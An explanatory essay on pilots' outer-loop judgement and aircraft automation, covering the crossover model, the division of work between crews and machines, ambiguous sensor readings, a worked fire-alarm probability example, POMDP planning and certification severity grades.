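# Pilots' Outer-Loop Judgement and Its Replacement by Automatic Control

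## Inner loops, outer loops and the pilot's part in each

Controlling an aircraft involves several feedback tasks that run at the same time but at very different speeds. The fastest keep the wings level, the nose at the right angle and the speed steady, with corrections every second or so. Slower ones hold a course or an altitude, and the slowest determine where the aircraft is going and whether it should still go there. Engineers call the fast tasks inner loops and the slow ones outer loops, because each slow task sets the target for a faster one. Machines have taken over these loops roughly from the inside outward since before the First World War, and on a modern airliner they close nearly all the inner ones. People are left mostly with outer-loop judgement, which means deciding what the situation is and what to aim for when the information is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Designers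 and regulators now have to consider whether a fixed program, or a controller trained on data, could make those decisions too.

### One flight in four aircraft

On an ordinary 400-kilometre flight, with cloud on the way and thunderstorms that may reach the destination before the aircraft does, a pilot or an automatic system has to control four things. Attitude is the angle of the nose and wings to the horizon. Flight path is the altitude, the heading and the rate of climb or descent. Navigation is the route from one waypoint to the next. The conduct of the flight covers everything above navigation, including whether to continue, wait, turn back or land somewhere else.

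In a hand-flown light aircraft, the pilot closes all four nested loops. The pilot decides to pass west of the storms, chooses a new heading, banks perhaps 20 degrees to turn onto it, and controls the bank with the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft. The pilot corrects the bank every second or so, checks the altimeter a few times a minute, compares the map with the ground every few minutes, and may think hard about the storms only twice during the flight.

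The same flight divides up differently in other aircraft:

| Loop | Hand-flown light aircraft | Modern airliner on autopilot | Remotely piloted aircraft (typical larger type) | Fully autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Pilot | Autopilot and flight-control computers | Onboard computers | Onboard computers |
| Flight path | Pilot | Autopilot, to targets from the crew or the flight management system | Onboard autopilot, to the remote pilot's targets | Onboard computers |
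| Navigation | Pilot | Flight management system, along a route the crew entered | Onboard computers, along a route the remote pilot can change | Onboard computers |
| Conduct of the flight | Pilot | Crew, with air traffic control and the airline | Remote pilot; a stored program if the radio link fails | Software, within limits people set before departure |

*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA study of how pilots and automation should share the work, shows an airliner's controls as three loops. A pilot can enter the inner loop through the control column, the intermediate loop through the panel that sets headings and altitudes for the autopilot, and the outer loop through the keyboard of the flight management system, the computer that stores the route and steers along it. If loops are classed only as inner or outer, the intermediate loop counts as outer because it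 sets targets for attitude. Automation developed in the same order, from the inner loop outward. The earliest automatic controllers only held the wings level. Later ones held a heading and an altitude, then followed radio beams, and then flew a whole stored route.

McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, offered a rule of thumb for telling which loop is inside which: "the higher the bandwidth, the more inner the loop". Bandwidth here means how fast a change the loop can follow. They also explained why the outer loops need the inner ones. A pilot who uses the elevator to correct altitude while watching only the altimeter, and ignores pitch, will usually overshoot the altitude and then overshoot it again on the way back. Controlling pitch first, and using pitch to control altitude, damps this oscillation.

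An aircraft's flight path alone may not show how hard the pilot is working to hold it. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) compared measures of flight-path accuracy with measures of the pilot's control movements, and found that in large transport aircraft the control movements gave information about performance that the path measures did not.

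### Delay, and why people struggle in fast loops

Feedback means measuring the difference between the desired and actual states and acting to reduce it. If a correction arrives late enough, it pushes the aircraft the wrong way because the error has already changed sign.

McRuer, an engineer, spent decades measuring how pilots behave as part of such a loop. In one experiment in the 1974 review, a professional instructor pilot watched a screen that showed only an error, driven by a random-looking signal. The pilot tried to hold the error at zero with a stiff stick gripped between thumb and forefinger, while the experimenters changed what the stick controlled. When stick position set the rate of movement, the pilot's output was a scaled copy of the error, about 0.14 seconds late. When it set acceleration, the pilot had to respond to how fast the error was changing, and the delay grew to 0.43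 seconds. The pilot responded very differently in the two tasks, but the combined response of pilot and machine kept much the same form.

That regularity is the crossover model. It describes the pilot (Y_p) and the aircraft (Y_c) as one unit:

Y_p · Y_c = (ω_c / s) · e^(−τs)

In ordinary time, this means the output changes at a rate equal to ω_c times the error τ seconds earlier. The factor 1/s represents accumulation over time, and e^(−τs) represents a pure delay. The crossover frequency ω_c, in radians per second, measures how aggressively the pilot and aircraft together correct errors. At this frequency, a wave going round the loop comes back the same size as it went in. The loop strongly corrects errors that vary more slowly than this and hardly corrects faster ones.

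Stability depends on how late the wave is when it comes back. Half a cycle late, or 180 degrees, and each correction feeds the error it should cancel. Accumulation alone costs a quarter of a cycle, 90 degrees, at every frequency. The delay costs a further ω_c·τ radians, or 57.3·ω_c·τ degrees. What remains is the phase margin:

phase margin = 90° − 57.3 · ω_c · τ

If the pilot's delay τ is 0.3 seconds, a fast attitude loop with a crossover of 3 radians per second has a phase margin of 90 − 51.6, or about 38 degrees. The aircraft is flyable but overshoots a little before it settles. In a flight-path loop ten times slower, at 0.3 radians per second, the margin is about 85 degrees and the delay has almost no effect. This is because the delay is a seventh of the roughly two-second cycle in the attitude loop, but only just over one per cent of the 21-second cycle in the flight-path loop. If the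 crossover rises to 5.2 radians per second, the margin falls to zero and the aircraft swings back and forth indefinitely.

Measured values are in this region. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as a typical human delay and list the pilot's dynamics as the final limit on the crossover frequency. In the data that McRuer and Krendel fitted, pilots controlling a rate had a crossover of 4.75 radians per second and a delay of 0.18 seconds, for which the formula gives a margin of about 41 degrees. In the harder task of controlling an acceleration, the crossover was 3.25 radians per second and the delay 0.33 seconds, which gives a margin of about 29 degrees. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a study of harmful interactions between pilots and aircraft, includes an example in which the combined loop reaches 180 degrees of lag at 6.17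 radians per second, or about one cycle a second.

A pilot could avoid all this by correcting gently, but would track the target less accurately. McRuer and Krendel derived an approximation in which the mean-square error, for a target moving at frequencies up to ω_i, is about (ω_i/ω_c)²/3 of the target's mean-square movement. With ω_i at 1 and ω_c at 3, that fraction is 1/27, so the typical error is about a fifth the size of the movement. If ω_c drops to 0.3, the loop is that accurate only for movements slower than about one cycle a minute. Gusts are much faster than that, so a pilot or an automatic system has to run a fast inner loop. *Operational basis for crossover model conformance during compensatory tracking*, a later test of the model, describes skilled pilots trading workload against performance, with the phase margin shifting as they do.

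The same arithmetic explains the remotely piloted column of the table. A signal takes about half a second to go out and back through a geostationary satellite, before any processing. If the whole link adds one second to the pilot's 0.3-second delay, the margin at 3 radians per second is minus 133 degrees, and even a skilled pilot can't keep the loop stable. At 0.3 radians per second, the margin is still a comfortable 68 degrees. A remote pilot can therefore choose altitudes and headings over such a link, but an onboard computer has to hold the wings level.

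McRuer and Krendel called the model inaccurate far above or below the crossover frequency, and its numbers come from practised, motivated men who gave one task their full attention. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy add in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2020) that models of this type may fail when something goes badly wrong with the aircraft, because they assume steady conditions. This matters because people particularly want a skilled pilot in an abnormal situation.

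### Choosing the target

By this reckoning, the slow loops are easy to keep stable. If the formula still held for a decision about the storms that plays out over 20 minutes, which is well beyond anything the experiments covered, a pilot could think for a minute and still have a phase margin of more than 70 degrees.

The equation does not capture what makes the decision hard. In the laboratory, the experimenter set the target and the screen displayed the error, but in flight no instrument displays the difference between the present plan and the right one. For example, weather radar shows a heavy return across the route, but a crew ten minutes ahead reports a smooth ride. The forecast has the storms reaching the airport at six, but it was an hour off this morning. There is fuel for 40 minutes of waiting, or less if the alternate airport is also closing. The pilot has to work out what is happening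 before there is any error to correct. The lower loops cannot correct a mistake at this level, because they only keep the aircraft accurately on the plan the pilot has chosen, even if it leads to the wrong place.

Such choices can arise from changing weather or from a contingency, an event that makes the planned flight unsafe or impossible, such as a failure, a closed airport or a lost radio link. Designers can write rules for many contingencies in advance, but fixed rules work poorly for ambiguous readings and for failures nobody listed. Certifiers give some designs "crew credit", which means they count on the pilots to respond in a certain way.

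The inner loops do affect judgement in one respect. McRuer and Krendel listed "a reduced potential for coping with the unexpected" as a drawback of demanding manual control. A pilot who is struggling to hold attitude has little attention left for storms, which has always been one of the better arguments for autopilots.

In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen divided human performance into three levels, according to how much conscious reasoning it takes. Skill-based performance is smooth, practised and almost automatic, like holding the wings level through light turbulence. Rule-based performance means recognising a familiar situation and applying a stored procedure, as when an engine-fire warning sounds and the crew runs the engine-fire checklist. Knowledge-based performance is needed when no stored procedure fits and people must reason from what they understand about the system. For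 example, a crew may see the fuel in one tank falling too fast while the engine readings look normal. The cause could be a leak, a faulty gauge or a valve left open. The remedy for one can make another worse, so the crew has to form a theory and find a way to test it.

These levels match the loops only loosely, with skill in the inner loops and knowledge in the outer ones. Many outer-loop decisions are rule-based, such as those made when the reported visibility is below the legal minimum for an approach. Inner-loop control can also require knowledge-based work, as it did after the engine failure on a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989, one of the unpredicted failures that Billings lists. The failure left the crew without hydraulic power for the flight controls, and they had to work out how to steer with the thrust of the two remaining engines.

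### Who should do what

The usual starting point for dividing work between people and machines is a 1951 American report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It listed people as better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long experience, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. It listed machines as better at responding fast, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, computing, storing information briefly and then clearing it, and doing many things at once. The lists look sensible in light of the crossover model, because they assign machines the fast loops, where a 0.3-second delay hurts performance, and leave the choice of target to people.

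Forty years later, Billings gave much the same reasons for keeping a pilot: people pick out signals in noise, reason under uncertainty, and form abstractions that let them handle a new problem by analogy with an old one. Billings added that computers could learn from experience only in narrow, well-understood domains. Both accounts describe the machines of their day. Machine pattern recognition has improved greatly since 1951, so the lists are better read as claims to test against current systems than as settled facts.

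Handing a task to a machine also creates new work for the person, who has to set the machine up and watch it, and better machines do not remove this difficulty. Fitts's lists do not account for this work because they treat each task as something one can hand over whole. Field studies that Billings cites suggest that automation can cut workload in cruise, when it is already low, and raise it during climb and descent near airports, when it is already high.

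Billings replaced the two lists with a range that runs from direct manual control to autonomous operation, which needs no attention from the pilot. The first step beyond direct control is manual control with assistance, such as a display that shows which way to steer. Shared control comes next, with computers modifying the pilot's inputs and blocking some of them. In management by delegation, the pilot gives the autopilot a heading or an altitude to hold. In management by consent, the automation carries out a plan but waits for approval at each important step. The Airbus A320, for example, will not leave its cruising altitude on a programmed descent until a pilot acts to allow it. In management by exception, the automation carries on unless a pilot objects.

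One aircraft can occupy several of these positions at once. The A320's protection against excessive bank or pitch normally works autonomously, even while a pilot is flying by hand. Billings worried that in the upper part of the range, pilots would gradually become less involved in the work. Requiring their consent was meant to prevent that, but it works only if pilots think before consenting, and Billings admitted that nobody yet knew how to keep consent from becoming perfunctory.

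### Deterministic, written by people, predictable

A controller may be deterministic, it may follow rules that people wrote, and its users may be able to predict what it will do. Any of these properties can be missing while another is present, but arguments about replacing pilots with software often treat the three as one.

A deterministic controller always gives the same output for the same inputs and internal state. For example, the simplest autopilot in the work of Eraslan and colleagues multiplies the error by one fixed number and the rate of movement by another, then adds the results. An engineer chose the form of the rule and can explain what each number does.

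An adaptive controller changes its own parameters in flight. The more advanced autopilot in the same work compares the aircraft's motion with that of an ideal reference model and keeps adjusting its gains to reduce the difference, so it can compensate if a control surface loses part of its effect. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, a NASA presentation on certifying learning systems, argued that most adaptive controllers are deterministic, although people often assume otherwise, and that their behaviour varies because the conditions they adapt to vary. A controller that starts from the same conditions and has the same history should behave the same way again. Jacklin did see a problem if the controller has to restart in flight, because its adjusted parameters are part of its internal state, and after a restart it may respond differently to the same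 gust.

A learned controller's behaviour comes from fitting to data or simulated experience. Most current examples are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights set during training. A controller whose weights keep changing in flight is adaptive as well as learned. If engineers freeze the weights before take-off, the controller is normally as deterministic as the simplest autopilot.

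Predictability depends on the user as well as the machine. Even rules written by people can surprise a crew, as they did on an Airbus A321 approach to East Midlands airport that Ebbatson describes. The pilots had switched off the autopilot and were flying by hand, with guidance from the flight director, a display that shows where to steer. They had not selected its approach mode, so it gave no cue to descend, and the aircraft flew through the descent path and ended up high. The crew noticed, turned the flight director off and carried on with the basic instruments, but the approach became unstable and the tail struck the runway. Investigators gave most weight to the pilot's handling, but the crew had also expected the flight director to behave differently, even though it had followed its rules exactly.

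This happens often enough to have a name, automation surprise, which appears in the title of Woods and Sarter's *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998). In a later book, Billings traced the main problems of aviation automation to its complexity, coupling (a change in one part affects others), autonomy and opacity. All four can increase even in software written entirely by people.

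A frozen neural network can be deterministic even though nobody wrote its rules and reading its weights will not tell a pilot, or in most cases the engineer who trained it, how it will respond to an unfamiliar combination of readings. Determinism is still useful because it lets investigators replay a failure exactly. It also means that a network that passes a test will pass it again on the same inputs, but it gives no assurance about inputs that nobody tested.

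Pilots might still be able to predict a learned controller from its behaviour. Billings argued that pilots judge automation against an internal model, built from knowledge of how it normally behaves. They do not read source code to build that model, so a learned controller that responded smoothly and consistently could, in principle, be easier to anticipate than a hand-written autopilot with dozens of modes, at least in conditions its pilots had already seen.

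## Why fixed rules can fail on ambiguous readings and unlisted failures

An automatic controller can respond only to the readings its sensors have produced. Suppose two situations produce the same history of readings, but the safe action in one is dangerous in the other. A deterministic controller does the same thing in both, so it gets one of them wrong. Better programming can't fix this, because nothing in the readings distinguishes the two situations.

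Control theorists have a precise version of the argument. In supervisory control theory, a supervisor is a program that watches a system and permits or blocks some of the events that could happen next. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) defines it as a function from observed histories to decisions:

S: P(L) → Γ

Here L is the set of all sequences of events that can occur, P removes from each sequence whatever the supervisor cannot observe, and Γ is the set of decisions open to it. If two sequences s and s′ look the same to the supervisor, so that P(s) = P(s′), then S(P(s)) = S(P(s′)), which means it makes the same decision after both. Memory does not help, since anything the supervisor remembers also comes from the observed history. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) states the standard theorem that a supervisor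 can exactly enforce a specification if and only if the specification is controllable and observable. A specification is controllable, roughly, if meeting it never depends on the supervisor blocking an event it cannot block, such as an engine failure. It is observable if it never requires different decisions after histories that look the same.

Choosing at random does not help much either. If two situations give the same readings but need different actions, a controller that picks the right action for one with probability p picks the right action for the other with probability at most 1 − p. It therefore fails at least half the time in one of the two.

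*The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005), a NASA review of how crews handle emergencies, describes a 1996 incident on a Boeing 757. A blocked pitot tube, the probe that senses airspeed, caused one of the aircraft's computers to send a false speed to the captain's indicator and the autopilot in use. The autopilot commanded the nose up to 18 degrees, and the automatic throttles moved to very low power. Both responses would have been reasonable if the aircraft had been flying too fast, but that one reading could not distinguish excessive speed from a blocked tube.

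The argument applies to pilots too. A pilot who sees only the false airspeed has no more information than the autopilot. The 757's crew had other indications, but these included contradictory warnings of overspeed and stall, which badly confused them. Burian and colleagues write that the Swissair 111 crew could not tell at first whether an odd smell and a small, short-lived cloud came from a fire or from the air conditioning. NASA's slides on recurring patterns in accidents (2009) include ambiguous situations with too little information to find the best course of action.

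If pilots do better than a program when the same readings fit two situations, there must be a specific reason. They may have readings that the program lacks, a better idea of which situation is more likely, or an action available that is tolerable in both. Sometimes it is enough to wait for more readings. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes an autonomous aircraft on final approach while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The aircraft's sensors report the vehicle's position with some error, so a single report may not show whether the vehicle is about to cross. A sequence of reports can show much more, if enough of them arrive before the aircraft has to land or go around.

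### The length of the list

Engineers also have to think of a failure before they can write a rule for it. Suppose they list 1,000 things that can fail on an aircraft and write a procedure for each one. Those failures can combine into 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2) and about 166 million triples (1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6). At one procedure a minute, day and night, it would take most of a year to write procedures for the pairs and over three centuries for the triples.

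Combinations of failures are common enough to matter. If each item fails independently on one flight in 100,000 (another invented number), any particular pair fails together on only one flight in ten billion, but there are so many pairs that some pair fails on about one flight in 20,000. Real failures are also not independent. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) mentions an engine that exploded and set off a large number of seemingly unrelated alerts.

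However, the raw count exaggerates the problem. A broken reading light and a weak fuel pump, for example, need no joint procedure. Designers can also group failures by their effect, because a crew that has lost hydraulic pressure needs much the same response whatever the cause. The number of combinations that need their own response is the more relevant figure, and it is far below 166 million, though nobody knows what it is.

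Even when each failure has its own checklist, several failures at once can be hard to handle. Burian and colleagues describe a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage in 1988. The crew estimated that they had completed all or large parts of 17 checklists, mostly from memory, in the 13 minutes before landing. One crew member recalled having time to consult the printed emergency checklists only twice.

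An unlisted failure is one for which the designers wrote no procedure, because they did not foresee it or thought it too unlikely. In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) call these "n+1" problems, because however many failures (n) the designers have covered, there can always be one more. The accidents they analyse include United 232, the Sioux City DC-10, and Qantas 72, in which software pitched the aircraft down in response to false data. They conclude that crews develop solutions to novel events through trial and error, and that unanticipated failures will probably keep pilots necessary even with advanced technology.

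Lists can also be incomplete because engineers did not consider some kinds of failure. In a 2006 report on certification, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) raised concern about safety assessments that left out certain structural failures and failures in the interaction between people and systems. Listing more component faults would not have filled either gap. Even when a failure is listed, the list may not cover its details. Burian and colleagues note that even a single, well-isolated malfunction often involves more than the published checklist covers.

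### A fire alarm, with numbers

The value of one more reading is easiest to see in an example. Every number in this one is invented.

An engine-fire alarm sounds on a twin-engined aircraft over mountains. The other engine is already running at reduced power, so shutting down the engine on a false alarm would be a serious mistake. In these conditions, there is one real fire for every ten false alarms, so the probability that the fire is real is about 0.09.

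Suppose leaving a burning engine running causes 100 units of harm, shutting down a healthy one causes 50, and a correct choice causes none. Shutting down is then the better choice when the odds of a real fire exceed 50/100, or 0.5. At odds of 0.1, the crew should keep the engine running.

Now the crew asks the cabin. With a real fire, there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody back there reports flames or smoke from the engine. Without one, the chance of such a report is 1.6 per cent. A report is therefore 50 times likelier if the fire is real, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

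0.1 × 50 = 5

Odds of 5 correspond to a probability of about 0.83, so the crew should shut the engine down. If no one in the cabin sees anything, the odds drop to about 0.02 and the engine should stay on.

| Rule | Average cost per alarm |
|---|---|
| Always shut down at once | 45.5 |
| Always keep the engine running | 9.1 |
| Ask the cabin, and shut down only on a report of fire | 2.5 |

A rule with no step for asking can't do better than 9.1, however carefully its designers chose between the two actions. Asking improves the result by up to about 6.5 units, so it is worthwhile as long as the delay loses less than that.

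The same arithmetic shows that a fixed rule is good enough when no further information would change the action. Suppose the second engine is healthy and an unnecessary shutdown does only 1 unit of harm. The break-even odds then fall to 0.01. Even a quiet cabin leaves the odds at 0.02, so the crew should shut down whatever the answer, and asking only wastes time.

The wording of a question also affects how useful the answer is. Suppose an anxious captain asks "Can you see the fire?" and this raises the chance of a false report from 1.6 to 16 per cent. A report is then only five times as likely when there is a fire as when there isn't. The odds of a fire rise to just 0.5, the break-even point, so the report gives the crew almost no help in deciding what to do.

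### How pilots get another reading

Besides asking the cabin crew, pilots can tell apart situations that look alike on the instruments by looking out of the window at the wing or the runway. They can also ask air traffic controllers what altitude the radar shows, or whether another crew has reported ice.

Pilots can also act to gain information. Suppose a pilot doubts an airspeed indicator that shows the speed dropping. Lowering the nose by a degree or two should make the speed pick up. If the needle does not move, or moves the wrong way, the instrument is suspect. The response helps distinguish a faulty indicator from a slow aircraft, since either could explain the earlier readings. The input has to be small enough to be safe in either case, which takes some judgement when the aircraft may be damaged.

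Delaying the irreversible step serves the same purpose. In the fire example, reducing the engine to idle might limit the damage from a real fire while keeping the engine available if the alarm proves false. But waiting can be the wrong choice, since fires spread and fuel runs out.

Fisher and colleagues explain why designers may find it hard to give a program the same access. An aircraft does not carry a sensor for every fault that would be obvious to a person. A human pilot would notice if part of a wing came off, even though no requirement tells the pilot to keep checking that both wings are there. An autonomous system would have to be designed to treat the loss itself as a fault, as well as the instability it causes, so that it avoided later manoeuvres that require two wings. Pilots also notice sounds and vibrations that may be missing from simulators and ground tests, and can recognise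 a sound as bad without having heard it before.

Adding cameras and microphones would close some of the gap in raw readings, but designers would still have to work out what the extra signals mean in faults they did not imagine. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a software copilot, built for a simulated air taxi, that shows one way to divide the work between software and pilot. When tall buildings disturb the satellite position, the software compares it with readings from a laser sensor and an inertial unit and warns the pilot of the discrepancy. If a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, the pilot notices and calls off the landing, and the software works out routes to other sites.

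### Agreement among displays and agreement with the world

That division of work follows a distinction that Mosier (2009) applied to the cockpit in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*. A judgement has correspondence if it is accurate about the physical world, and coherence if it is consistent with all the relevant information. Pilots seek correspondence directly when they judge their height above a runway by eye, from cues that are each a little unreliable. They seek coherence when they check that the engine readings, the autopilot mode and the navigation display are consistent with each other and with the stage of the flight.

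Early pilots worked mainly by correspondence, following railway lines and watching the clouds. Modern airliners can fly between cities with nothing visible outside, and Mosier argues that their crews now reach correspondence mostly through coherence. If the instruments are reliable and all agree, the picture they give is almost certainly true. But confirming that they agree takes slow, analytical checking, and the displays encourage a quick glance. Mosier cites the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. Its crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, and the cockpit looked right to anyone who did not also check the mode. The aircraft was in a mode in which almost the same setting commands a descent of 3,300 feet a minute.

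Software should be good at checking coherence, because it can compare hundreds of values many times a second for as long as it runs. But a coherence check can only reveal that readings disagree, and deciding which is correct takes an extra assumption. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later version of the air-taxi copilot, assumes in its main scenario that the laser and inertial sensors are more reliable than the satellite position, although it acknowledges that those sensors can fail too. If two of three sensors failed in the same way, for example because ice had blocked both, the working one would appear faulty.

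Instrument readings can also all agree when a flight is in danger. Mosier describes a landing in which every system is in order but a truck has stalled in the middle of the runway. Only looking at the runway or pointing a sensor at it would reveal the truck. In a study of incident reports that Mosier cites, pilots tended to rely on outside cues for traffic conflicts in good visibility and on cross-checking instruments for equipment problems. Many situations require both, and smoke or an odd noise can be important evidence of a fault in an electronic system.

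### Capacity for Maneuver

A pilot may also sense that something is wrong before working out what. Eraslan and colleagues model this with Capacity for Maneuver (CfM), the amount of control movement an aircraft still has in reserve. For actuator i, a device that moves a control surface, with command u_i and limit u_max,i, the remaining fraction is

c_i(t) = 1 − |u_i(t)| / u_max,i

An elevator at half its maximum deflection has c = 0.5, and one against its stop has c = 0. The model uses the smallest c_i at each moment, because the most strained actuator will reach its limit first. The root-mean-square of this minimum from the start of the anomaly onward is CfM^R. Dividing CfM^R by CfM_d, the reserve the designers want to keep, gives the overall CfM.

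The pilot in the model responds to an unusual change in the reserve:

F(t) = (d(CfM^R)/dt − μ_p) / (3σ_p)

Here μ_p and σ_p are the average and standard deviation of the rate of change in normal flight. A filter smooths and delays F to imitate human perception, producing F_0. When |F_0| reaches 1 (the smoothed rate is three standard deviations from the average), a switch K_t goes from 0 to 1 and the pilot takes over from the autopilot.

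In a second arrangement, an adaptive autopilot keeps flying and the pilot advises it with two numbers. One is μ (unrelated to μ_p), which sets how strongly the autopilot holds its commands back from the actuators' limits. A higher μ preserves more reserve but makes the aircraft follow its original command less closely. The model measures this loss as graceful command degradation:

GCD = rms(x_m − r_0) / rms(r_0)

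The original command is r_0, and x_m is the relaxed target that the autopilot follows. The other number is an estimate of Λ_f, the fraction of normal effectiveness that the actuators still have. Choosing μ is a small example of outer-loop judgement, since it means deciding how much of the goal to give up to gain a margin against whatever happens next.

To test the takeover, 15 people, one of them a pilot, used a joystick to follow a moving line on a screen while the simulated aircraft suddenly became harder to control. A sound told them when to take over. The average tracking error was 478 for the autopilot alone, 383 when the sound came 5.5 seconds after the change, 354 when it came at once, and 348 when the CfM formula triggered it after 1.1 seconds. The last two differ by an amount well within statistical noise. The formula gave the smoothest handover, with a jump in error of 26, compared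 with 82 for the immediate alert and 216 for the late one. Reserve alone was a poor measure of safety, because the autopilot on its own kept the most reserve by failing to use its controls effectively.

In the second arrangement, ten of the participants chose μ after two successive losses of actuator effectiveness. Together with the autopilot, they tracked the command better and kept more reserve than the autopilots did alone. They had learned during training that the best μ for a single anomaly did not work when two anomalies combined, which is a very small example of the combinatorial problem.

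These experiments give only weak support to CfM as an account of what pilots perceive. A formula computed the moment of takeover and a sound announced it, so nobody had to sense the shrinking reserve. An autopilot could run the same formula. In the second experiment, colours and sounds indicated how severe each anomaly was, and software supplied the estimate of Λ_f. The model does show that a controller can detect trouble without identifying the failure behind it, but this supports the case for automation at least as much as the case for pilots.

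### Programs that ask and people who don't

In the fire example, a program could query the cabin just as a human could. A programmer could write the rule "on a fire alarm, query the cabin; shut down only if the reply confirms it", and the program would get the full benefit of asking. A program could also determine, without being given this rule, that asking is worthwhile.

The usual framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Decision-Making-Based Path Planning for Autonomous UAVs* (2025), a survey of planning methods for drones, lists its six parts: the possible states S, the actions A, the probabilities T of moving between states, the rewards R, the possible observations Z, and the probabilities O of each observation. The program can't see the true state, so it keeps a belief b, a probability for every state. After taking action a and observing z,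 it updates the belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum predicts how the state may have changed, O weights the prediction by how well it fits the observation, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. This is the fire-alarm calculation, extended to allow for change over time. The program then chooses the actions with the best expected total reward, including actions whose only benefit is information. Given the numbers above, it would query the cabin whenever the penalty for delay was below 6.5 units, although nobody had written a rule about cabins and fire alarms. It could make a small control input to test a doubtful airspeed reading for the same reason. Related planners have also appeared in aviation research. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) cites a 2024 contingency manager for uncrewed aircraft based on Markov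 decision processes.

This answers most of the objection about ambiguous readings, but less of the one about unlisted failures. The program assigns probability only to the states in S, so a failure left out of S gets none, whatever the sensor readings are. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an extension in which the probabilities are uncertain but lie within given sets. This protects against wrong probabilities but does not add a missing state. Designers can include a state called "something else", but they have to specify what readings it would produce, which is difficult for a failure they haven't thought of. A learned controller doesn't need an explicit list but has a similar problem in conditions outside its training range.

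A program may be able to handle a failure without identifying it. Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer does the work of an autopilot, and the rules layer follows rules such as those of the air. The principles layer, which they compare to airmanship, takes over when no rule fits. For example, a failing drone may have to choose between crossing a prohibited boundary over empty land and coming down in a populated area. A ranking of outcomes settles the choice whether the cause is a dead battery or something no engineer has seen before. Much of what pilots do in a novel failure also follows general principles, such as keeping the aircraft under control, avoiding large movements and heading for a long runway. A program could follow these principles too, if it can recognise when the ordinary rules have stopped working and roughly predict the effects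 of its actions. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing such a layer.

People also have a limited stock of rules and often misread the evidence. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco that closely resemble the invented fire alarm. The experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. When the cockpit's alerting system falsely announced an engine fire, virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down anyway. Mosier, who worked on studies of this kind, reports that pilots later "remembered" several confirming indications that had not been there.

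In another experiment that Mosier describes, however, pilots who met conflicting information took longer to diagnose the problem and double-checked more. But under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and diagnosed problems less accurately. Burian and colleagues explain that stress narrows attention to the most striking cue and reduces working memory, so it interferes with the reasoning needed to handle an unlisted failure. Stress affects practised control movements much less.

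Their review of 107 incident reports suggests how large the effect might be. Of the 22 "textbook" emergencies, which mostly involved a single, well-rehearsed malfunction with a good checklist, 19 were handled well, compared with only 6 of the 85 others. These figures are not failure rates for crews, because the reports were voluntary, the problem sometimes lay with the checklist or with someone outside the cockpit, and "not handled well" includes outcomes much less serious than an accident. Still, crews did best on the emergencies that would be easiest to automate, and the reports give no reason to assume that crews are reliably good at the rest.

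The same-readings argument proves that no controller, human or automatic, can be right every time in situations it cannot tell apart, but not that pilots outperform programs. Whether they do depends on how often crews can get evidence the sensors miss, how often that evidence would change the best action, and how often crews actually use it, all of which have to be measured. Crews may have to use it very often. In the invented alarm example, suppose a pilot sometimes asks the cabin and otherwise shuts the engine down at once, as the pilots in the simulator did. With the figures in the table, that pilot would have to ask on about 85 per cent of alarms just to match a program that always leaves the engine running.

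## What certification rules assume pilots will do

Before any airline crew has flown an aircraft, its manufacturer has to decide how far to rely on pilots. The main US rule for this is 14 CFR 25.1309, which covers the systems of transport aircraft, including airliners. Under this rule, the manufacturer can take into account the response it expects from pilots when judging how dangerous a failure is, without estimating how often pilots will get that response wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, involved a failure condition whose danger Boeing had judged this way.

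### Severity and probability

The company applying for certification starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers work out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or went wrong. These outcomes are called failure conditions. Loss of cabin pressure at cruising altitude, for example, is a failure condition, and a stuck valve is one failure that could cause it. The engineers grade each condition by severity and then have to show that it is rare enough for its grade. The grades and limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, which gives guidance on how to comply with a rule.

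| Grade | Effect on the aircraft and its occupants | Effect on the crew | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort or significantly more work | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Too much work or distress to be relied on to do every task accurately | About 10⁻⁷ |
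| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | About 10⁻⁹ |

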